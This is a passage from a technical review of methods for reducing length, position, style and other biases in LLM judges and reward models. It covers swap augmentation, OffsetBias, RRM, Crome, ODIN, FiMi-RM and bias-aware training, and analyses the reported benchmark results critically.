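The LLMBar result still has some value, because recognising a polished answer to the wrong question is useful, and the judge also improved by 14 points on the handmade pairs. However, the result is weak evidence that the judge can resist other kinds of misleading answers.

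### Swap augmentation

The last row of the table covers swap augmentation, which includes every training pair in both orders so that position no longer predicts the label.

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) had used the method a year earlier in *JudgeLM*. They collected 100,000 training questions and paired answers to each, mostly from 11 open models. GPT-4 then scored both answers and explained the scores, at a cost of about $4,000. JudgeLM learned to write the two scores first and then, if needed, the reasons. When they swapped the order of two answers, they therefore also had to swap the scores and the references to each answer in GPT-4's explanation.

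Swap augmentation raised the positional agreement of a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 examples from 73.5% to 78.9%, while agreement with GPT-4's verdicts barely changed, from 75.9% to 76.5%. The judge still leaned towards the first answer. Verdicts that shifted in favour of the first position fell from 19.8% to 15.3% of pairs, and those that shifted in favour of the second fell from 6.7% to 5.8%.

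Park and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. Swap augmentation raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 5.0 points on LLMBar, 0.2 on HHH-Alignment and 1.8 on MT-Bench. With it, positional agreement rose from 88.5% to 91.9% on LLMBar, stayed at about 88% on MT-Bench, and fell from 93.2% to 90.0% on HHH-Alignment.

The amount of training data may explain part of this difference. In Zhu and colleagues' tests without swapping, increasing the training set from 3,500 to 100,000 examples raised the same judge's positional agreement from 73.5% to 82.6%, a larger gain than swapping produced. Park and colleagues trained on about 80,000 pairs even before swapping them, so their judge had less position bias left to remove.

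Park and colleagues' gain in accuracy may come from more training on comparisons, because swapping doubles the number of comparisons in a training set that consists mostly of single-answer scores. A control that repeated each pair in its original order would separate this effect from the effect of changing the order, but they don't report one.

Swapping also can't correct any other preference in the labels. JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's verdicts, and in JudgeBiasBench a change in length still overturned most of the correct verdicts of its 7-billion-parameter version.

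### Results for the reward model

Park and colleagues also tried OffsetBias on FsfairX, the reward model trained on the RLHFlow mixture. They trained a second reward model from Llama-3-8B on 71,500 examples of FsfairX's training data plus OffsetBias, then merged its weights with FsfairX's in equal proportion. They chose this over training FsfairX directly because further training can make a model forget what it has learned.

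They tested the result on RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, divide into four main categories. Average accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.8%:

| Category | FsfairX | Merged with OffsetBias model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 80.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 90.6 |

The largest gain, on Chat Hard, isn't independent of the LLMBar results, because 419 of the category's 456 pairs (92%) come from LLMBar, according to Lambert and colleagues. The Neighbor and GPTInst subsets, whose construction most resembles the off-topic method, make up about half of the category.

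The gain on Reasoning is better evidence of a general improvement, because those pairs compare correct code or mathematics with faulty versions. But merging might have helped even without OffsetBias, since averaging reward models' weights was proposed as useful in its own right. Park and colleagues report no result for merging with a second model trained only on the 71,500 ordinary examples.

The reward model's overall accuracy on EvalBiasBench rose from 71.3% to 77.5%. Its accuracy on the length cases doubled from 41.2% to 82.4%, but its accuracy on the familiar knowledge cases fell from 91.7% (22 of 24) to 58.3% (14 of 24). Park and colleagues suggest that their methods for constructing the data may not cover every bias type.

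These counts overstate the amount of evidence, because reversing the order of a pair can't change a reward model's verdict. Counted by pair, the fall is from 11 of 12 to 7, which could be chance, since a sign test gives p = 0.125 even if no pair changed in the other direction. The total rose by 5 pairs out of 80. The counterexamples don't necessarily do harm on familiar knowledge, since the generative judge improved there after training on the same ones.

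### Bias in the opposite direction

GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of the 8,504 rejected answers in OffsetBias (88%), while the chosen answers come from various models and existing datasets. A judge could therefore fit most of the new pairs by marking down answers that read like GPT-4's, without finding what is wrong with them.

Park and colleagues suggest that the judge either learned to focus on errors or learned to reject the qualities of GPT-4's writing. EvalBiasBench can't distinguish between these explanations, because the answer with the appealing feature is always the wrong one.

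The generative judge's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose by about 4 points, which is partial evidence that it did not simply learn to penalise GPT-4's style. GPT-4 is one of the six models whose answers MT-Bench compares, and it is probably the strongest, so it should often deserve to win. If the judge had simply penalised its style, agreement with human votes should have fallen.

The reward model's results are less reassuring. In 100 of the 358 Chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer and a much weaker model wrote the worse one. In another 190, the better answer came from a 70-billion-parameter chat model and the worse one from a smaller or older model. The better answer in such pairs is usually also the more polished one, so a judge that penalised polish would do worse on them.

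The drop from 99.4% to 97.2% is a net loss of 8 pairs. FsfairX originally got only 2 Chat pairs wrong, so at most 2 verdicts could have improved, and a sign test gives p < 0.04 whether 0, 1 or 2 did. The decline is therefore probably real, although the merge could have caused it. The published scores don't show whether the losses were among GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction" and might be an unstable solution. They advise using OffsetBias only to supplement other preference data. They tested only one mixture for each type of judge, so their results don't show how large a supplement can be before it causes over-correction.

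*RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) does not follow this advice. It trains chat models on the full set of 8,500 pairs alone, using scores from the OffsetBias reward model. One reason it gives is that the reward models often scored the rejected answer above the chosen one in another preference dataset. But the OffsetBias reward model had already been trained on the OffsetBias pairs, so its agreement with their labels is weak evidence that its scores are reliable.

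Park and colleagues name two further limits. They worked only with comparisons between two answers, so their results may not apply to judges that grade one answer at a time. They also wrote some of the deceptive answers in EvalBiasBench by hand, and real models may rarely make such mistakes.

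## Training reward models to separate quality from cues

Park and colleagues had to choose which biases to counter before writing any preference pairs. Other researchers have looked for ways to train reward models with less hand-picking of biases. Some use rules to build additional pairs, while others keep the original pairs and change the model or its loss.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

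RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs no list of biases and no new text. It takes answers that are already in the dataset and attaches them to the wrong prompts. Here is an invented pair of this kind:

- Prompt: "How long should I boil an egg?"
- Chosen: "About seven minutes for a soft yolk."
- Rejected: a long answer about the causes of the First World War, with headings and bold type, borrowed from another prompt.

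The borrowed answer loses because it doesn't address the question, however well it did under its own prompt.

To build the pairs, Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, which matches each prompt with two other examples. The prompt's own two answers and the four from those examples form 15 possible pairs. The original pair keeps its label. Eight pairs combine one of the prompt's own answers with one from another example, and the prompt's own answer is labelled as the better one. They label the remaining six pairs, which contain only answers from other examples, as ties.

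Each answer in the dataset therefore wins four mixed pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt is equally common among the winners and losers of these pairs. This includes length, bold type, and features that nobody has thought to measure.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to the RLHFlow mixture of 700,000 pairs. Many of the new pairs are too easy to be useful for training, so they took a random half of them and kept only those where an ordinarily trained model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original pairs gave 2.4 million examples. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs. In the enlarged set, the lengths were much better balanced, and the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average.

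Their main judge, built on Google's Gemma-2-9B, reads both answers and gives the probability that the first is better, so it isn't a reward model in the strict sense. The table shows its percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

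A smaller judge with 2 billion parameters improved less, from 71.0% to 72.3%. Reasoning scores fell for both judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why the reasoning scores didn't rise but not why they fell.

The loss doesn't seem to be inherent in the method. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, retrained RRM on UltraFeedback as a baseline for their own method. They used three base models, each as a pairwise judge and as a reward model that scores one answer at a time. Compared with ordinary training, RRM improved Reasoning in five of the six cases and improved Chat Hard by 7 to 13 points in all six.

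RRM's gain on Chat Hard warrants the same caution as OffsetBias's. Many of the worse answers in that category respond to a different instruction, and RRM adds training pairs with the same mistake. The judge may therefore have become better at noticing off-topic answers without becoming much less sensitive to length or formatting.

Liu and colleagues also tested sensitivity to a cue more directly by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They trained one judge in the ordinary way and one with RRM, then had each pick the best of 8 or 64 new answers, some of which began with the phrase. The RRM judge picked answers with the phrase less often. It also did better in a similar test with emojis.

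*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) pursues the same goal by training a reward model on answers generated to fool it. The paper reports that this makes reward models harder to exploit, and also that RRM's borrowed answers are effective.

### Adding a named cue to the rejected answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues target five named features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They illustrate jargon with a question about the benefits of exercise:

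- Plain version: "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight."
- Jargon version: a sentence that begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and goes on to fat metabolism in the same style.

To create training data, the researchers took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and the chosen answer stayed labelled as the better one. In the exercise example, a good plain answer would be preferred to a jargon-filled version of a worse one. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and used them to fine-tune four reward models that had already been trained on Skywork. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

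They tested the models on their matched pairs, each judged by three people. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

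The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
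| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improves only for vagueness and jargon. The intervals are probably wider than necessary because they were calculated as if the verdicts before and after training were separate samples, although both sets of verdicts concern the same pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for lists and flattery to over-correction. Before the extra training, the models already liked lists about as much as people did, and they liked flattery less. Training lowered both preferences because the feature always appears in the losing answer of the added pairs. Developers using this method should therefore measure the human preference first and add pairs only for features the model prefers more strongly than people do.

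The human votes are a weak standard for measuring miscalibration on length and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among the three annotators by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting at random between two options would average 0.75, or a little less if they could also vote for a tie, as these annotators could. The annotators averaged only 0.72 on length and 0.74 on flattery, even with ties and three-way splits excluded. No model could match such majorities reliably, so a small change in miscalibration on these features means little. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 0.86, but three of the study's own authors annotated that feature.

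The models can also learn about several features at once. Training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness reduced skew towards longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. Skew towards jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. The training also lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9 points.

### Rewriting the quality instead of the cue

Srivastava and colleagues' own method, Crome, starts from what makes an answer good rather than from what might mislead a judge. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, identifies attributes such as factuality and relevance, which they call causal attributes, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. Crome then trains the reward model to prefer the better version.

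Take an invented question, "Why does bread rise?":

- Chosen: "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps."
- Rejected: "Yeast gives off oxygen, which the dough traps."

This pair differs in factuality and little else, but improving an answer often changes its surface features too. A clearer explanation may be longer, for example, so a judge could still learn to reward length.

Crome's second kind of pair is meant to prevent this. It puts the same two answers under an unrelated question, such as "How many players are there in a volleyball team?", and labels them a tie. Neither answers that question, so any differences between them should earn no reward. Srivastava and colleagues do the same with the original answers in the dataset. These pairs closely resemble RRM's ties between two borrowed answers, but both answers in a Crome pair come from the same question.

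If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

The tie loss is the average of the ordinary loss with the first answer as winner and the ordinary loss with the second as winner. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. With the scores of 2.0 and 0.5 from the Federal Reserve example, it is 0.95. The total loss adds the tie loss, with equal weight, to the Bradley-Terry loss on the original and rewritten pairs. (The published formula has a stray minus sign before the tie term, but the explanation beside it makes the intention clear.) As in RRM, a filter keeps a new pair only if an ordinarily trained model is wrong or unsure about it.

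The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench in per cent. The pairwise judge comes before the slash and the reward model after it.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 / 79.1 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 87.8 / 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2 / 72.7 | 82.0 / 78.2 | 83.2 / 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 67.0 | 70.7 / 72.5 |

Crome has the highest average in every case. Most of its lead over RRM comes from Safety, where it is 6.5 to 12.4 points ahead, and from Reasoning. On Chat Hard, RRM wins three of the six comparisons. On Chat, Crome does worse than ordinary training in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

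These gains may come from fewer errors rather than less bias. Crome's rewritten pairs reflect Gemini's judgments of what is true, relevant and safe, so the judge may have learned more about quality. Consistent with this, Crome's lead over RRM for the Gemma-2-9B pairwise judge fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini as the rewriter. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as a sign that the method's strength goes beyond the rewriter's knowledge, but about half of the original lead seems to depend on which model does the rewriting.

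They also tested the judges on reWordBench, which applies 23 changes to RewardBench that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The benchmark was not yet public, so they rebuilt it with advice from its creators. The Gemma-2-9B pairwise judge did better with Crome on 21 of the 23 changes, but its accuracy fell by 19.8% of its original value, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome's higher scores on the altered pairs therefore come more from its higher starting accuracy than from greater resistance to the changes.

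Crome did worse on both benchmarks when Srivastava and colleagues trained it on the rewritten pairs alone, without the tie pairs. They also tried two other kinds of tie. One pairs an answer with its paraphrase, and the other rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style. Ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, but the matched-content ties did best on reWordBench.

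### A separate score for length

The other family of methods leaves the preference pairs unchanged. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, called heads, one for quality (s_Q) and one for length (s_L). During training, the reward is the sum of the two scores. Afterwards, the developer discards the length head and uses only s_Q.

Without further instructions, the model would have no reason to put length in one head and quality in the other. Three loss terms arrange this:

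ranking loss = −log σ( s_Q(y⁺) + s_L(y⁺) − s_Q(y⁻) − s_L(y⁻) )

length loss = |ρ(s_Q, length)| − ρ(s_L, length)

orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|

The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores, so the model can still use length to explain the labels. In the length loss, ρ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The first part of the length loss pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, and the second part pushes the length score to track length as closely as possible.

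The third term pushes the two heads' weights, w_Q and w_L, to be perpendicular, so that the heads draw on different features of the model's internal state. The model could satisfy this term and half of the length loss by setting w_Q to zero, so Chen and colleagues normalise both sets of weights.

They trained the model from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. Kendall's τ, a correlation based on rankings, fell from 0.42 between reward and length to 0.01. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Splitting the test pairs by which answer is longer shows what changed:

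| Reward model | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The gap narrows from 47.5 points to 37. But ODIN still picks the wrong answer more than half the time when the better one is shorter, even though its scores have almost no correlation with length. Those pairs may be harder or have less reliable labels. The length loss may also target the wrong comparison. It measures correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts, calculated separately for chosen and rejected answers. A judge has to compare two answers to the same prompt, and the loss doesn't directly stop it from favouring the longer one.

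### Fitting a curve to the length bias

Scores can depend heavily on answer length even when the Pearson correlation between the two is zero. This happens, for example, if answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens get average scores of 0, 1 and 0. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address this with FiMi-RM, which learns how scores vary with length before removing that relation.

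The method has three stages:

1. An ordinary reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss and acquires a length bias.
2. A small second network sees only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward model's score.
3. The reward model trains again, now with a penalty if its scores correlate with the small network's predictions.

If s is the reward model's score and b is the small network's prediction from length alone, the losses for the second and third stages are

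fitting loss = −|ρ(s, b)|

debiasing loss = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ) + |ρ(s, b)|

The fitting loss changes only the small network and makes b follow s as closely as length allows. The debiasing loss changes only the reward model. Its first term keeps the reward model consistent with the preference labels, and its second reduces the correlation between s and b. In the example above, the small network would learn to predict 0, 1 and 0, which correlates perfectly with the scores, so the reward model would have to change those scores. The reward model could then adopt a length bias of a different shape, so in the third stage training alternates between the two networks every 8 steps.

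Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The fitted curves rose in nearly a straight line for short answers, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones. This is evidence against a straight-line correction, but it may be only weak evidence against ODIN. ODIN also reduced the ranking correlation to almost zero, and that measure would detect any curve that keeps rising. FiMi-RM's distinctive advantage would be on curves that rise and then fall.

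The longer answer was better in 58% of the 5,000 test pairs. FiMi-RM was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on those pairs, more accurate on the rest, and slightly less accurate overall.

### Useful length and imperfect rewriting

Zhao and colleagues argue that this loss doesn't show worse judgment, because a model can get every pair in the first group right by picking the longer answer, without understanding either. On this view, some of the ordinary model's accuracy came from that shortcut, so FiMi-RM could lose accuracy without discarding useful information. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for ODIN's small drop, since 66% of their test pairs favour the longer answer.

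The reply is reasonable, but the figures also fit the opposite explanation. If longer answers in the first group won because they contained more information, a model that no longer rewards them has become worse at judging quality. Both methods push the correlation between reward and length towards zero, which in effect assumes that quality and length are unrelated. As Xu and colleagues showed, preference labels can't confirm this assumption, and it does not hold on SummEval. Accuracy on pairs with the same content at two lengths would be more informative.

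A correction for length can vary with the prompt, because a request for a detailed report deserves a longer answer than a request for a date. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2025 method, ALBM, in which a separate component analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. They also cite a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that leaves the trained model unchanged. It estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length and subtracts it from the score.

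Separating out a cue also requires someone to name and measure it. A program can easily count length, but vagueness is much harder to measure. Chen and colleagues leave other cues to future work. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Beyond Reward Hacking*, that extends the idea to other cues, including flattery, by penalising a reward model for depending on them. The developer still has to specify each cue in advance.

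Rewriting can handle cues that are hard to count, but it relies on the rewriter changing nothing else. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of added length shows how difficult that is. The short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one is wordier, but also recommends 30 minutes a day, names suitable activities and mentions a stress hormone. A judge that prefers it may be responding to the extra information.

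As a safeguard, GPT-4o rewrites each answer twice. It first adds the feature, then removes it from the result, and the test compares the two rewrites. Any habit that GPT-4o brings to all its rewriting should then appear in both. The safeguard doesn't control for details that GPT-4o adds and removes along with the feature, such as the 30 minutes a day.

In the training pairs, GPT-4o rewrites only the rejected answer, so a reward model could learn to mark down GPT-4o's style, as with OffsetBias and GPT-4. The test wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every test pair.

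Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites are imperfect and can add noise. To address this in practice, they place pairs of answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties, which needs no further rewriting. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, the number of irrelevant features has little effect on how well a model learns what matters. The proof assumes that rewrites are perfect and that improving an answer never changes a cue such as length.

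Borrowed answers avoid the rewriting problem, but their labels are sometimes wrong. Under RRM's rules, a harmful answer to the right prompt beats a harmless answer borrowed from another prompt, and two borrowed answers tie even if one is safe and the other unsafe. Liu and colleagues recognise this and suggest filtering such pairs with a safety model, or having a language model check the labels against written rules.

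These rules also can't remove flattery, which depends on the prompt, and they might strengthen it. An answer written for the prompt can echo the user's opinion, but a borrowed answer rarely will, so the winning answers would agree with the user more often. Countering flattery therefore requires pairs in which some winning answers and some losing answers agree with the user, so that the judge learns to check whether the user is right.

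## Training on injected biases with reinforcement and contrastive learning

Most of the methods so far train one kind of judge on a few cues at a time, which the developer adds or balances. Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, tried to reduce many biases together in both generative judges and reward models. Their method, bias-aware training, adds rejected answers with a planted cue to the training data, then trains generative judges with reinforcement learning and reward models with a contrastive loss.

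### Planting the cue

The method starts from an ordinary preference pair. GPT-4o writes an additional rejected answer that has a selected cue, such as a confident tone, and a subtle fault. The original chosen answer is still labelled as better.

In one published example, the user asks, "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky". The chosen answer gives 4 in a spooky voice. The planted answer says the result is "undoubtedly" 666 and that everyone recognises this number as eerie. It combines a wrong sum with a confident tone, which is the bias cue.

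GPT-4o then checks every new pair and discards the 11.9% in which the planted answer turned out better than the chosen one. Because GPT-4o is checking its own work, Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with a model from another family, Qwen3-235B, and the two models agreed on 83.7% of pairs. The researchers conclude that the choice of checker has little practical effect, but this agreement is weak evidence for that. GPT-4o kept 88.1% of the pairs, so a checker that approved every pair would have agreed with it more often than Qwen3-235B did.

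The human check is more convincing. The two doctoral students who checked the benchmark also examined 100 of the training pairs that GPT-4o kept. The chosen answer was still better in 96, and the intended cue was present in 87. The cue was missing most often from the concreteness pairs (4 of 14). A pair with a fault and no cue can still teach a judge to find faults, but teaches the judge nothing about the cue.

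### Rewarding correct verdicts

The generative judge is first trained with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's judgments and reasoning, which teaches it the expected format. It is then trained with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge writes four judgments of each pair, and each judgment receives a reward. Training makes the judgments that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

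If one of the four verdicts is right, the rewards for correctness are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The correct judgment's reward is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. If all four verdicts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and this reward has no effect.

The judge also earns a reward for presenting its reasoning and verdict in the required format. Neither reward depends on why the judge chose an answer. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that when the reward depends only on the final verdict, every token gets the same credit, so the judge has no direct guidance on which criteria to choose or how to weigh them.

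This matters for planted cues because a judge can earn the reward on the sum either by noticing that 666 is wrong or by marking down the word "undoubtedly".

### A loss with several rejected answers

For reward models, Zhou and colleagues use a loss called InfoNCE. It compares the chosen answer with the original rejected answer and any number of planted ones at the same time:

loss = −log [ e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + e^(s(x, y⁻)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(s(x, ỹᵢ)/τ) ) ]

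The symbols are the same as in the Bradley-Terry loss, and ỹ₁, ỹ₂ and so on are the planted answers. The temperature τ, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how strongly score differences affect the loss. The fraction is the probability of picking the chosen answer from the whole set. With no planted answers and a temperature of 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0, the original rejected answer 0.5, and a planted answer 1.5 because its formatting raises its score. Without the planted answer, the chosen answer has a probability of 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. With it, the probability falls to 0.71 and the loss rises to 0.35. Training also pushes the planted answer's score down about seven times as hard as the original rejected answer's, because the push is stronger for bad answers that the model currently scores higher.

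The reward models that Zhou and colleagues use for comparison are trained with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − (s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻))). The loss is zero once the chosen answer scores at least 1 point higher than the rejected one, so such pairs have no further effect on training.

### Effects of the data and the loss

The table compares bias-aware training with ordinary training of the same base models. Accuracy is the percentage of correct verdicts on JudgeBiasBench, first on the original pairs and then with the cue injected. BSR is the percentage of correct verdicts that the cue overturns.

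| Judge | Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy with cue | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | Bias-aware | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Bias-aware | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Bias-aware | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

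BSR falls by about half for the generative judge and by roughly two-thirds for the reward models. These reductions are large, but the test resembles the training. Both use the same seven rewritten cues and definitions, although GPT-4o wrote the training answers and Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote the test answers.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the Qwen reward model with each loss on each dataset, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the data. The table gives BSR in per cent.

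| Loss | Ordinary data | With planted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 33.3 | 14.4 |
| InfoNCE | 30.4 | 12.2 |

Changing only the data and keeping the hinge loss reduces BSR by 18.9 points. Switching to InfoNCE reduces it by another 2.2 points. A developer could therefore get about 90% of the improvement without changing the loss.

Zhou and colleagues attribute InfoNCE's advantage to comparing the chosen answer with several rejected ones at once. But InfoNCE also had a lower BSR on ordinary data, where each chosen answer is paired with only one rejected answer, so the small advantage may be due more to the hinge loss's cut-off or to chance.

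For the generative judge, most of the reduction in BSR comes from reinforcement learning on the planted pairs. The untrained Qwen model has a BSR of 26.9%, and supervised fine-tuning alone only reduces it to 26.4%. GRPO without fine-tuning first reduces it to 12.7%, and the full method, which uses both, reduces it to 10.8%. When both steps use only ordinary data, BSR is 20.7%.

The reasoning in the fine-tuning examples may also matter. Judges first fine-tuned on GPT-4o's reasoning ended with a BSR of 10.8%, compared with 12.1% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 14.1% for Gemini-2.0-Flash's and 14.3% for verdicts alone. Zhou and colleagues say that reasoning consistently helps, but Gemini's lowered the BSR by only 0.2 points compared with verdicts alone. GPT-4o also wrote the planted answers, so its reasoning may prepare judges especially well to spot the faults in them.

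Removing the format reward raises BSR from 10.8% to 13.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge then tends to give a verdict without reasoning first.

They also trained Qwen2.5 generative judges and reward models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges of both kinds were more accurate. BSR fell with size for generative judges but was low at every size for reward models.

### The cost

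Zhou and colleagues' generative judge scores lower on all four general benchmarks after bias-aware training. The largest fall is on JudgeBench, from 53.4% to 49.7%. These results don't fit their claim that the gain in robustness "does not come at the cost of general judgment ability".

Both reward models also score lower on JudgeBench, by 2.6 points for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama, but they do slightly better on the other three benchmarks. The loss function may be responsible for the drop on JudgeBench. Adding the planted answers raised the Qwen model's JudgeBench score from 60.9% to 63.1% with the hinge loss, but lowered it from 62.3% to 58.3% with InfoNCE. The hinge loss might be a good trade for many developers, since it gives up 2 points of BSR for almost 5 points on JudgeBench.

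Adding more planted pairs made the generative judge less accurate without reducing its bias. The table shows BSR and the percentage of correct verdicts on each benchmark for different ratios of planted to ordinary pairs.

| Planted : ordinary | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:4 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| 1:4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
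| 2:4 | 15.1 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| 3:4 | 11.1 | 72.3 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| 4:4 | 11.9 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 53.2 | 56.5 |

Raising the ratio from 1:4 to 4:4 cut the RMB score from 60.7% to 53.2%, and BSR rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too many planted answers can dilute the quality signal and encourage overfitting to the cues. Some of the decline could also come from greater sensitivity to position, because these benchmarks count a generative judge's verdict as correct only if it is right in both answer orders.

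BSR jumps to 15.1% at 2:4 for no obvious reason. If BSR can vary this much between similar training runs, the differences of 2 or 3 points between teachers, or with and without the format reward, are weak evidence. The drop from 20.7% to about 11% is less likely to be due to chance, because it appears at three of the four ratios.

The reward model is less sensitive to the amount of planted data. Increasing the number of planted answers per ordinary rejected answer from one to four lowers BSR from 12.2% to 11.3% and the RewardBench score from 90.6% to 89.1%.

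### Signs of over-correction

After bias-aware training, all three judges are more accurate with the cue than without it. The Llama reward model is right on 77.2% of the original pairs and 83.7% of the pairs with the cue added. If it had learned to ignore cues, adding one should make little difference. Over-correction is a possible explanation, but this is an inference from the figures, and Zhou and colleagues don't discuss it.

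Accuracy and BSR together give the approximate number of verdicts that changed in each direction. The table shows the number that became wrong before the slash and the number that became right after it.

| Judge | Ordinary training | Bias-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | 680 / 310 | 350 / 590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 770 / 170 | 280 / 430 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 750 / 150 | 220 / 410 |

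Injecting a cue mostly turned correct verdicts into wrong ones after ordinary training, but mostly turned wrong verdicts into correct ones after bias-aware training. For the Llama reward model, the injection corrected about 60% of the original mistakes. Instability alone wouldn't produce mostly corrections, because each judge started with far more correct verdicts than mistakes.

A learned penalty on style cues such as length and formatting would explain the result. In the added training pairs, these cues appear only on the rejected answer, and the benchmark also puts them on the worse answer, so BSR can't show whether a judge is robust to the cues or penalises them.

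The training data again put identity cues only on rejected answers, but the benchmark puts statements such as "I am a woman" on the better answer, so it can partly test whether the judge learned to penalise them. If it did, its BSR for gender and race should be high. Zhou and colleagues report only overall figures after training, which could hide such an effect because identity pairs make up just 21% of the reward models' test. If every newly wrong verdict was on an identity pair, the Llama model's BSR on those pairs would be around 45%, with an overall BSR of only 9.3%. The true figure is probably much lower, but results for each bias would show whether the training had made the judge more prejudiced.

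The higher accuracy could have other explanations. The planted answers contain faults, so the judges may have become better at finding faults, including any that Gemini introduced when it rewrote the test answers. But better fault-finding in general should also have raised accuracy on the original pairs, where all three judges did slightly worse. The judges may also have learned to recognise text rewritten by a language model. But Gemini rewrote both answers in the style tests, so this would help there only if the judges reacted to the kind or extent of the rewriting.

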